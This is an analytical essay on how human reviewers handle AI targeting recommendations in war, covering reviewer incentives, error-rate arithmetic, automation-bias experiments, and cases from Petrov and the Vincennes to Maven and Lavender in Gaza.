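If superiors punish a lost target and a mistaken strike equally, a reviewer protects herself by rejecting any recommendation she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If they punish a lost target nine times as heavily as a mistaken strike, she approves until she is 90 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong. If they reverse the penalties, she rejects it once she sees a 10 percent chance that it is wrong. Few reviewers would consciously make this calculation, but the penalties change their incentives even when their authority, time and evidence stay the same.

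Santoro argues that policy should set the balance between missed threats and harm to civilians, and that no individual should have to settle it under fire. A performance review that counts approved targets can set that balance by accident. Reviewers in Elish's crumple zone, who expect to take the blame for every machine error, may err the other way and reject too much. Freedom to refuse therefore means that a reviewer who had good grounds for doubt should not suffer because the target turned out to be real, though refusals should still be open to scrutiny. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan similarly calls for "institutional support" for reviewers, alongside training, time and authority.

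### The arithmetic of review

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system or staff. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong. A careful reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong ones and rejects 5 percent of the right ones. A hurried reviewer catches 10 percent of the wrong ones and rejects 1 percent of the right ones.

| | Wrong ones caught | Right ones rejected | Total approved | Wrong ones approved |
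|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Hurried reviewer | 10 | 9 | 981 | 90 (9.2%) |
| Careful reviewer | 60 | 45 | 895 | 40 (4.5%) |
| Careful reviewer who reads the same faulty record as the system | 0 | 45 | 955 | 100 (10.5%) |

The hurried and the careful reviewer both have full authority to overrule, and both use it. The hurried reviewer barely improves on having no review. The careful one prevents 50 more mistaken approvals but also rejects 36 more good targets.

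In the last row the reviewer is just as diligent, but all the mistakes come from an outdated record that she also relies on. Her catch rate would be near zero, which the table rounds to zero. She still rejects some good recommendations for other reasons, so the share of mistakes among her approvals rises slightly.

More generally, if $q$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and $f$ the share of right ones that she rejects, then the share of mistakes among approved recommendations is

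$$\frac{q(1-c)}{q(1-c)+(1-q)(1-f)}.$$

This is lower than $q$ only if $c$ is greater than $f$. A reviewer who rejects recommendations at random does not change the share of mistakes, no matter how many they reject.

A second careful reviewer would reduce the 40 mistakes to 16, but only if the two of them tend to miss different things.

More accurate software makes the careful reviewer look worse. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 recommendations are right and her catch and rejection rates stay the same. She catches 6 of the 10 wrong ones and rejects about 50 right ones, so nearly nine in ten of her refusals are mistaken. She still reduces the share of mistakes from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent. But a superior who looks only at her refusals may conclude that she is getting in the way, and the pressure on her to stop refusing would grow.

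How often real reviewers catch bad advice is a question for experiments.

### The time budget

A reviewer needs time to consider each decision carefully. One person making 1,000 decisions in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. If twenty people split those decisions and worked in parallel, they would have about 29 minutes for each.

Each person has 29 minutes per recommendation only if nobody sleeps and only one person looks at each one. If four of the 20 must review every recommendation, each person handles 200 and has about seven minutes for each. With twelve-hour shifts, that falls to under four minutes. If one commander must sign everything, the commander again has 86 seconds for each recommendation, however large the staff.

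These figures don't measure any real campaign. A force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day may have reviewed most of them weeks earlier, as US forces apparently had before their first strikes on Iran. Strike counts also leave out rejected proposals, and armed forces rarely publish how many people checked a target or for how long. The budget is more useful for testing a plan in advance. If a headquarters expects a certain number of new proposals a day, it can work out how much attention each one could get.

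How the staff divide their time also matters more than the average. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 proposals are tanks in open country and 100 are buildings in towns. A single reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each tank would finish the tanks in five hours and have more than 11 minutes for each building. Twenty reviewers could spend more than four and a half hours on each building. But someone has to sort the easy cases from the hard ones first. If the software does the sorting, a farm tractor it has mistaken for a tank will get only 20 seconds of review.

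## How people respond to machine advice in experiments

Researchers can count how many people follow wrong advice in an experiment because they know which advice is wrong, whereas in combat nobody has the right answers at the time. Kahn and colleagues describe the evidence on how armed forces actually interact with AI as limited. Some existing experiments test whether people follow wrong advice, while others ask whether they would approve a strike or how much they trust a machine.

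### Identifying aircraft at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a short aircraft recognition test. They compared the results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022. To make the groups similar, they used only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

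Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. They practised on five pictures, with no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten test rounds followed, each with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The first five were easier, and the picture always showed enough to identify the aircraft. In the last five, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

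After giving an answer, participants usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training. Participants then saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep it or switch. In one of the nine conditions, they got no advice and no chance to switch. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so even the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong about half the time.

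The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of trials, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The cadets were better at the task, though, and identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 percent, about what guessing between two answers would produce. Someone who is guessing can reasonably defer to a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests, so some of the public's switching may not have been bias. Cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but the practice scores came from only five pictures and are a rough measure of skill.

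### What the percentages count

The paper also reports a second pair of rates, 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets, from a statistical model that used only the trials in which the AI was wrong. The first pair is lower because it counts the same kind of mistake as a share of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

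| AI advice in the easier rounds | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Modelled rate when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| 95% confidence interval for the modelled rate | 15.0–21.3% | 4.4–12.1% |
| Trials coded as algorithm aversion | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The higher pair better indicates what happens when a reviewer receives a bad recommendation, but it does not show how many errors people missed, because the coding counts automation bias only when somebody switches answers. If a cadet mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy, the AI makes the same mistake, and the cadet keeps the answer, the coding apparently treats this as a correct rejection of wrong advice, although nobody has caught the error.

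Wrong advice can only change the mind of someone whose first answer was right. If first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, 52 percent of the public and 77 percent of the cadets started with the right answer. Of those who did, about 35 percent of the public and 11 percent of the cadets would have switched to the wrong one. This estimate is rough because the test rounds had time limits and the practice rounds did not, but it suggests that the gap between the groups may be wider than in the published rates.

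The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues define it as failing to switch after correct advice, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. They write that they looked only at trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their totals are too high for that. With 702 people, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 1,560 trials with AI advice of any kind, and about 524 for the 236 cadets. The reported totals are 1,592 and 516. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, only about half of the trials with AI advice should have involved a contradiction.

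The aversion rates therefore seem to include people who gave the right answer, received the same answer from the AI, and had no reason to switch. Under this coding, a participant who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would show "algorithm aversion" in half of all trials, which is close to the rates in the table. The raw count also supports this reading, because the advice was correct in roughly 800 of the public's trials, and 718 cases of aversion would mean that people ignored correct advice nine times out of ten. It is much more likely that many of them already agreed with it.

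Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer. If the measure also counts people who agreed with the system, the rates of 44 and 45 percent are very weak evidence of how often cadets reject good advice. The finding that cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice does not depend on this measure.

### How far the West Point result carries over

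Participants gave an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a commander often sees the recommendation first. Someone who has already formed a view, and has just been reminded of it, probably finds it easier to resist a wrong suggestion. The experiment may therefore underestimate automation bias in a headquarters where commanders see the software's recommendation before forming their own view.

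It also tested only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a reviewer assumes that a building is not a hospital because no alert appeared. The design could not detect errors of omission because participants who got no advice could not revise their answers.

The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of the 529 whom the course director had invited. They earned a small amount of course credit for finishing the survey, however well they did. They are future officers, but they have not yet spent years approving targets, and the test put them under pressure only for seconds at a time. Members of the public took the test three years before the cadets, when language models were not yet widespread. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology.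 That is a fair point about the task, but less so about how people feel about advice from an AI.

Cadets paid attention to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5 percent of trials when it had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when it was still in training. Whether it was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The public barely responded to either description. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, so the comparisons are safer than the levels.)

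In this experiment, the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong just as often as the one described as untested, so the cadets' response was not the well-calibrated trust that Kahn and colleagues take it to be. It would have been if the descriptions had been accurate. An officer who relies on a supplier's account of its own testing is in much the same position as the cadets.

The paper suggests that the cadets did better because of their military education, including training in AI, but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. The cadets did know more about AI than the public, but in the statistical model, neither a person's background in AI nor their trust in it significantly predicted whether they would follow wrong advice. The cadets may instead have taken the task more seriously, or been better at it in ways that the five practice pictures did not measure.

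### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 members of the public came from a larger experiment in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, and cities in China and Russia (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024).

People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those with the strongest background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Responses also varied with the difficulty of the task, a person's general trust in AI, and how competent the adviser was said to be.

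A short introduction to AI could therefore make a nervous reviewer too trusting, though the study compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned. The study also provides little evidence about real expertise, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Among the West Point cadets, 33 of 236 did. The index that placed people on the curve was based mostly on their familiarity with AI and their experience of using it, and someone can have both without knowing when AI will fail.

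### Deciding whether to shoot

One study showed participants the advice on screen while they were still deciding, which is closer to how a soldier would use image-recognition software. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports two rounds of experiments with trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each participant played a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched film clips in which a stranger appeared and took out an object, and used a mouse to aim and shoot if they saw hostile intent.

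In one set of clips the object was a rifle or a camera, and in the other it was a gun or a phone. The stranger's clothing or gender also varied. Some clips carried text labels like those image-recognition software produces, and the researchers deliberately made some of them wrong. Each participant saw 12 clips.

In the first round, with 54 participants, the labels had no significant effect on whether people made the correct decision. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred the footage and tested 27 new participants. The labels again had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that in fairly simple situations, where people feel confident in what they can see, both the fears and the hopes about this kind of software may be premature.

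That confidence was often misplaced. In the clear clips, when the stranger wore military clothing, carried a rifle and had a wrong label, the researchers' model estimated the chance of a correct decision at 94 percent. When the rifle became a camera, the chance fell to 32 percent, and in the blurred clips it fell from 87 to 20 percent. Most participants would therefore have shot a person holding a camera. The researchers attribute the errors to the camera's unusual shape.

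Correct labels could in principle have prevented many of those shots, but the model showed no overall benefit from them. They might have helped a little in the camera clips, because the model did not estimate their effect there separately. If the person with the authority to fire took such a shot despite a correct label, the person would be wrong and the software right, which is the opposite of the usual worry about automation.

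The sample was also too small to show that labels do nothing. In the blurred version of the rifle-and-camera clips, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label. A gap of that size would matter in combat, but with 27 people it was not statistically significant. The researchers had told participants beforehand that labels could be wrong, which probably made them more careful than a soldier whose software has worked well for months.

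### Approving strikes in Israel

A much larger study used a decision more like a commander's. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

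*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when the researchers provided more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

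Shereshevsky uses the result to challenge legal and ethical scholars, who often write as if people will defer to a targeting system until their own judgment is little more than a formality. He argues that they repeat this without evidence and ignore research showing that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. With more than 2,000 military participants, the study is good evidence that such deference is not inevitable.

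But the result compares responses to two sources of advice, not to good and bad advice. People who approve fewer strikes when the recommendation comes from software may be rejecting good advice or trusting the human officers too much. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing which strikes deserved approval. Judging the effect of the extra detail requires the same knowledge. The detail closed the gap between the two groups, but that is an improvement only if it helped people separate sound recommendations from unsound ones.

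Being suspicious of a machine in an experiment is also different from staying suspicious through weeks of work. Participants know that someone is interested in their decisions, and they do not have hundreds of other targets waiting.

### What officers say about trust

Paul Lushenko, of the US Army War College, studied more senior people, but he asked about their attitudes. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the US military draws its future generals and admirals. He gave each officer nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). He randomly varied nine features across the descriptions, such as the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust in the technology, and he converted the ratings to a scale from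 0 to 1. Nearly 100 usable responses produced more than 800 ratings (Lushenko 2024, *Trust but verify*).

Civilian deaths affected the officers' trust most, lowering it to 0.47 at the highest death toll. Trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous technology and 0.68 when people and the machine shared control. It rose from 0.59 for the least precise technology to 0.70 for the most precise, and international regulation also raised it. These preferences are demanding and fairly sensible, but the officers had the precision and the death toll in writing. Someone reviewing a real recommendation has to work these out, often from the system's own estimates.

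Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 cadets from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains officers at civilian universities. They were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to work with less accurate technology, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. This fits poorly with the caution of the West Point cadets, although the ROTC cadets were describing their attitudes while the West Point cadets were identifying aircraft.

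Trust is also an unreliable guide to what officers will accept. In a separate experiment at the same two war colleges, Lushenko (2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*) randomly assigned officers to scenarios in which AI worked at the tactical or strategic level, under human or machine oversight. Officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare that go against their own preferences. The officers were supporting the adoption of a technology, not approving a particular strike, but the result shows that officers who are sceptical of AI won't necessarily reject it.

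The West Point results also show a mismatch between trust and behavior. Cadets trusted AI slightly more than the public did, scoring 0.61 compared with 0.59 on the researchers' scale, yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. An armed force that asked its reviewers how much they trust the system would learn little about whether they will catch mistakes.

### Advice that is nearly always right

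An automated aid's accuracy can make its mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in a medical informatics journal, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This is probably because someone who has never seen a system fail has little reason to check it.

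A more accurate system can be safer even when reviewers miss a larger share of its mistakes. If a system makes one mistake per 100 recommendations and the reviewer misses 80 percent of its mistakes, an average of 0.8 mistakes per 100 recommendations get through. If it makes ten and the reviewer misses 40 percent, four get through. The more accurate system does less harm, but human review contributes less to its safety, and people are least prepared for the mistakes that remain.

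The military experiments used systems too inaccurate for any armed force to knowingly buy. The West Point adviser was wrong half the time, and the Australian labels were wrong about half the time. Participants who met an obvious mistake every few minutes had good reason to stay alert, so they may have resisted bad advice more often than a reviewer whose system is right 98 percent of the time.

### Where the experiments agree about catching errors

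The military experiments give little evidence that soldiers simply obey a machine. Cadets rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one, wrong labels did not significantly change Australian participants' decisions, and Israeli participants were warier of software than of human officers.

In the first two cases, participants could compare the advice with a picture in front of them. At West Point, Kahn and colleagues deliberately left the harder rounds out of their analysis of automation bias because those rounds hid one feature of the aircraft, so participants could not verify the advice themselves. A commander who approves a target from a one-line summary is much more like a participant in those harder rounds. The low error rates therefore apply to reviewers who have independent evidence and enough skill to read it.

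The Australian camera clips show that people need skill to interpret the evidence in front of them. Participants could see the object and still got it wrong, and correct labels did not reliably help them. A reviewer who always trusts what she sees over what the machine tells her will catch some of its errors and add some of her own. Lushenko cites research by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone.

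Studies have found different results on whether it matters that the adviser is a machine. Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when the information came from software, while West Point cadets treated an AI and a human analyst almost identically. The stakes may explain the difference, since the Israeli participants were considering strikes that could kill civilians, while misidentifying an aircraft on the cadets' survey had no consequences. The difference may also depend on what people could check. The cadets could look at the aircraft, and the gap in the Israeli study disappeared once participants had more detail. Both results would make sense if people rely on the source's reputation when they cannot judge the evidence, but nobody has tested that explanation across the two tasks.

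The two studies also differ on whether a background in AI matters. It affected the results among 9,000 adults but did not significantly predict errors in the smaller comparison with West Point. The smaller study could easily have missed a modest effect, because it had only 870 usable trials with wrong advice and its participants were all young and had been to university.

These experiments used labels, short verdicts and descriptions of systems. A language model can also give reasons, answer an objection and produce a second argument when the first one fails. That might help a reviewer find the weak point in a recommendation or persuade her to drop a correct doubt. A cadet's ability to resist a one-line verdict about an aircraft is poor evidence of which effect to expect.

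## What operators did with machine advice from 1983 to 2025

Investigators of a real attack, unlike experimenters, have to reconstruct what the system displayed and who looked at it, often from the memories of people who were frightened at the time. Official inquiries examined the American shootdowns of an airliner in 1988 and of allied aircraft in 2003. Evidence on the other cases is weaker, and some comes from a single person or from anonymous officers.

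### Petrov and the five missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow. Satellites watched American missile fields for the flare of a launch, and a computer analysed their signals. Shortly after midnight, the computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

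Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He knew the system was new and didn't think it was ready. His training had taught him that an American first strike would involve a mass of missiles, not five. Soviet ground radars had detected nothing, but this proved little in the early minutes because they could not detect a missile until it rose above their horizon.

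Petrov told David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999 that he had spent about five minutes among flashing screens, with a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even. Investigators found that the system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for a missile launch. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his log during the alarm. The Soviet government kept the incident secret, and most of what is known comes from Petrov and a retired general who described it in the 1990s.

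Petrov had no better sensor to check the computer's warning against, so he overruled it using what he knew about how a war would probably start. This reasoning worked because sunlight had produced only five false launches. If it had produced 200, the same knowledge would have made the warning more believable. Nobody can know whether a different report would have led to war, because his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation.

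### The Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system supplied data about the aircraft but did not recommend the attack. The crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was.

Most of the ship's data were correct. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. However, a separate console picked up a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters were known to use. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the shared civilian and military airfield that the airliner had just left. The console did not automatically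 follow a selected aircraft, and its operator had pointed it at the airfield. The military code appeared only once, but the crew entered the airliner into the system as an F-14.

They had reasons to believe the label. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. The aircraft was heading towards the ship and did not answer ten radio warnings. According to *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), a sailor checked the flight schedule but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the airport was in another time zone and the plane had left 27 minutes late. But one officer suggested it might be a commercial aircraft.

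The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between detecting the plane and deciding to fire. The captain, William Rogers, learned of the possible threat about four minutes before the decision and had less than a minute left once the aircraft came within about ten miles. He already had permission to fire at 20 miles but had waited because the aircraft was not emitting the electronic signals he expected from an attacker.

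In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, eventually shouting. His own display would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. Rogers fired two missiles, and both hit.

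Medical experts consulted by the inquiry suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress overlooks facts that don't fit what they expect. Cox describes another possible source of confusion. The computer changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 when it matched the ship's data with those of another American ship, then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew answered that it was descending, which was true of the jet. If this is what happened, the crew did consult the system, but the software had reassigned the number they were asked about.

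Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not settled the decision. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe found that Aegis had worked as designed, but he wanted the main screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so commanders would not have to look back and forth between displays.

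The inquiry, in which the US military investigated its own conduct, recommended no disciplinary action. Cox reports that the public version initially left out that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters. Some naval officers blamed Rogers for creating the danger by chasing the speedboats.

Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, a less advanced ship than the Vincennes, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He had also heard that it was an F-14, but his radar showed it climbing, and he detected no signals typical of a fighter. He even pointed his missile radar at it, which would probably have made a military pilot react, but the aircraft did not. Carlson did not tell the Vincennes what he had concluded because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave the crew a better picture than his.

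### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

Fifteen years later, Patriot crews made the opposite mistake and accepted a wrong classification. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. On 2 April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

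MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot shows its operators the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. In the Tornado case, the icon indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no reply. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the crew fired in self-defence under their rules of engagement.

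The Patriot operators didn't know that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. Even the aircraft's own crew thought it seemed to be working normally, according to FlightGlobal (2004). The Army had not prepared its operators for this kind of error. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) found that this information never reached their training. The units' culture instead emphasised "trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

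A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers 40 kilometres in about a minute, so the crew could not have investigated for long. They also had few people to ask. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars and sometimes to its own headquarters. The friend-or-foe system had also performed badly, as it had in many earlier exercises.

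Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a rare classification error was dangerous. There were two shootdowns in 41,000 coalition flights, or one in every 20,500. But of the 11 targets that US batteries fired on, those two friendly aircraft made up 18 percent. An operator who knew that the software almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile could still have had good reason to doubt a missile icon.

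The inquiries assigned blame differently. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause and that the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment had contributed. Hawley traced the operators' excessive trust to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board still wanted operators to have more control over the system.

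More control would have given operators a chance to object, but in the Tornado case the crew apparently made the decision to fire themselves. To refuse, they would have needed evidence beyond their screen and the unanswered query, such as another radar's track or the aircraft's planned route.

Operators outside the batteries also had trouble identifying friendly forces. FlightGlobal also describes an incident on 25 March in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the radar targeted it. The pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

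### Maven in Syria and Somalia

Air defence crews had minutes to identify an object that might hit them. Project Maven's image recognition instead helped American forces find people and vehicles to attack. One of its earliest known uses in a deadly strike was during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria.

Most American surveillance was pointed at al-Baghdadi's compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack on it. It is not known how long the commander had to look at the vehicle or what else he or she could check. A man named Barakat, who lost his right arm, told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died.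 The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the public account does not show that it assessed whether the people inside were a threat. Although a human observer could have spotted the same van and led the commander to the same mistake, the commander knew about this one because of Maven.

Shabibi also looked for a wider effect in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, according to Manson's book. Airwars compared its records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The deaths per strike below are calculated from its figures.

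| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike for the other 19. AI could have contributed to both increases, since Maven's purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks.

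Individual strikes may not have become more dangerous. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. These numbers are small enough that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Policy also changed in March 2017, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. Bot Mutiny reports that the administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period combines about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December 2017 would remove part of this problem, but would leave even fewer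 strikes to compare.

The number of strikes also depended heavily on who was president. Task & Purpose, citing Airwars, counts 219 airstrikes in Trump's first term and 51 in Biden's term. Strikes therefore fell sharply while Maven was spreading through the US military.

The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars relies largely on local reports, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. Official figures are not clearly more reliable. US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in 2018 and considered two credible. The Intercept (2019) found signs that the command might be counting all military-aged men killed in strikes as combatants. In 2020 the command told The Intercept that it was reassessing several allegations in light of Airwars' findings.

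The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of AI from changes in policy and tempo. Shabibi accepts this and writes that the secrecy around which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions about its role in civilian harm "nigh impossible". His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is sound. The Somali figures do not support Palantir's claim that its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

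Manson reports that early on, Maven's accuracy sometimes fell below 10 percent on unfamiliar terrain. This problem may not have affected its performance in Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. To find out what the software changed, investigators would need to know which strikes it contributed to, what it detected in each, and what the reviewers did next.

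### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed allegations about how quickly people approve a machine's recommendations concern Israel's use of AI in Gaza. The Gospel system mainly recommends buildings and other sites to attack, while the Lavender system, according to officers who used it, identifies people as suspected militants. Trabucco and Larsen describe Gospel as combining data from drones, satellites and other sensors, and Lavender as analysing patterns of behaviour.

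The Israeli army has confirmed that it uses Gospel. In November 2023 its website described a system that gives an analyst a recommendation, which is meant to match the analyst's identification completely. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that year that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system had produced 100 in a day. Neither statement included an error rate or a review time. Anonymous sources told the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that a person looked over the targets before each attack but did not need to spend long on them.

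The allegations about Lavender are more specific and come from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers whom Yuval Abraham interviewed for an April 2024 article in +972. They said the system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

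The officers said staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were correct. The wrongly marked people included police officers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. The officers said the army then let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

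One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check the target was a man, and that he "had zero added value as a human". Another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. The officers also alleged that, in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes on junior militants that it expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

In a response that The Guardian published, the army denied much of this and said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people forces could attack. It also said its directives required analysts to check independently that each target met the conditions in international law and the army's own rules.

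An army can require an independent check and still have an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name. The two accounts of what Lavender did are harder to reconcile. If it estimated the likelihood that someone was a militant, calling it a database leaves out its most important function. If it only displayed information that analysts had entered, the officers misdescribed it.

Later reporting suggests that a check lasting seconds may not have been the general standard. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction before the war, and reduced this to one when the war began. Finding even one would normally take more than checking the target's sex. But the newspaper also cited a soldier who said that some troops in the Gaza division had attacked people without confirming Lavender's predictions.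 Practice may have differed between units. The 20 seconds could also have been one officer's final check after others had looked for corroboration, although the officers in Abraham's article did not describe it that way.

The reported error rate is also hard to interpret. If 10 percent of the 37,000 people marked were not militants, 3,700 people were marked by mistake. But the sample may not have represented the whole list, and being on the list did not mean being attacked. No one has published an estimate of how many mistakes reviewers caught. Checking that a target was a man would catch a woman listed by mistake, but would miss a policeman or a man who had a militant's old phone.

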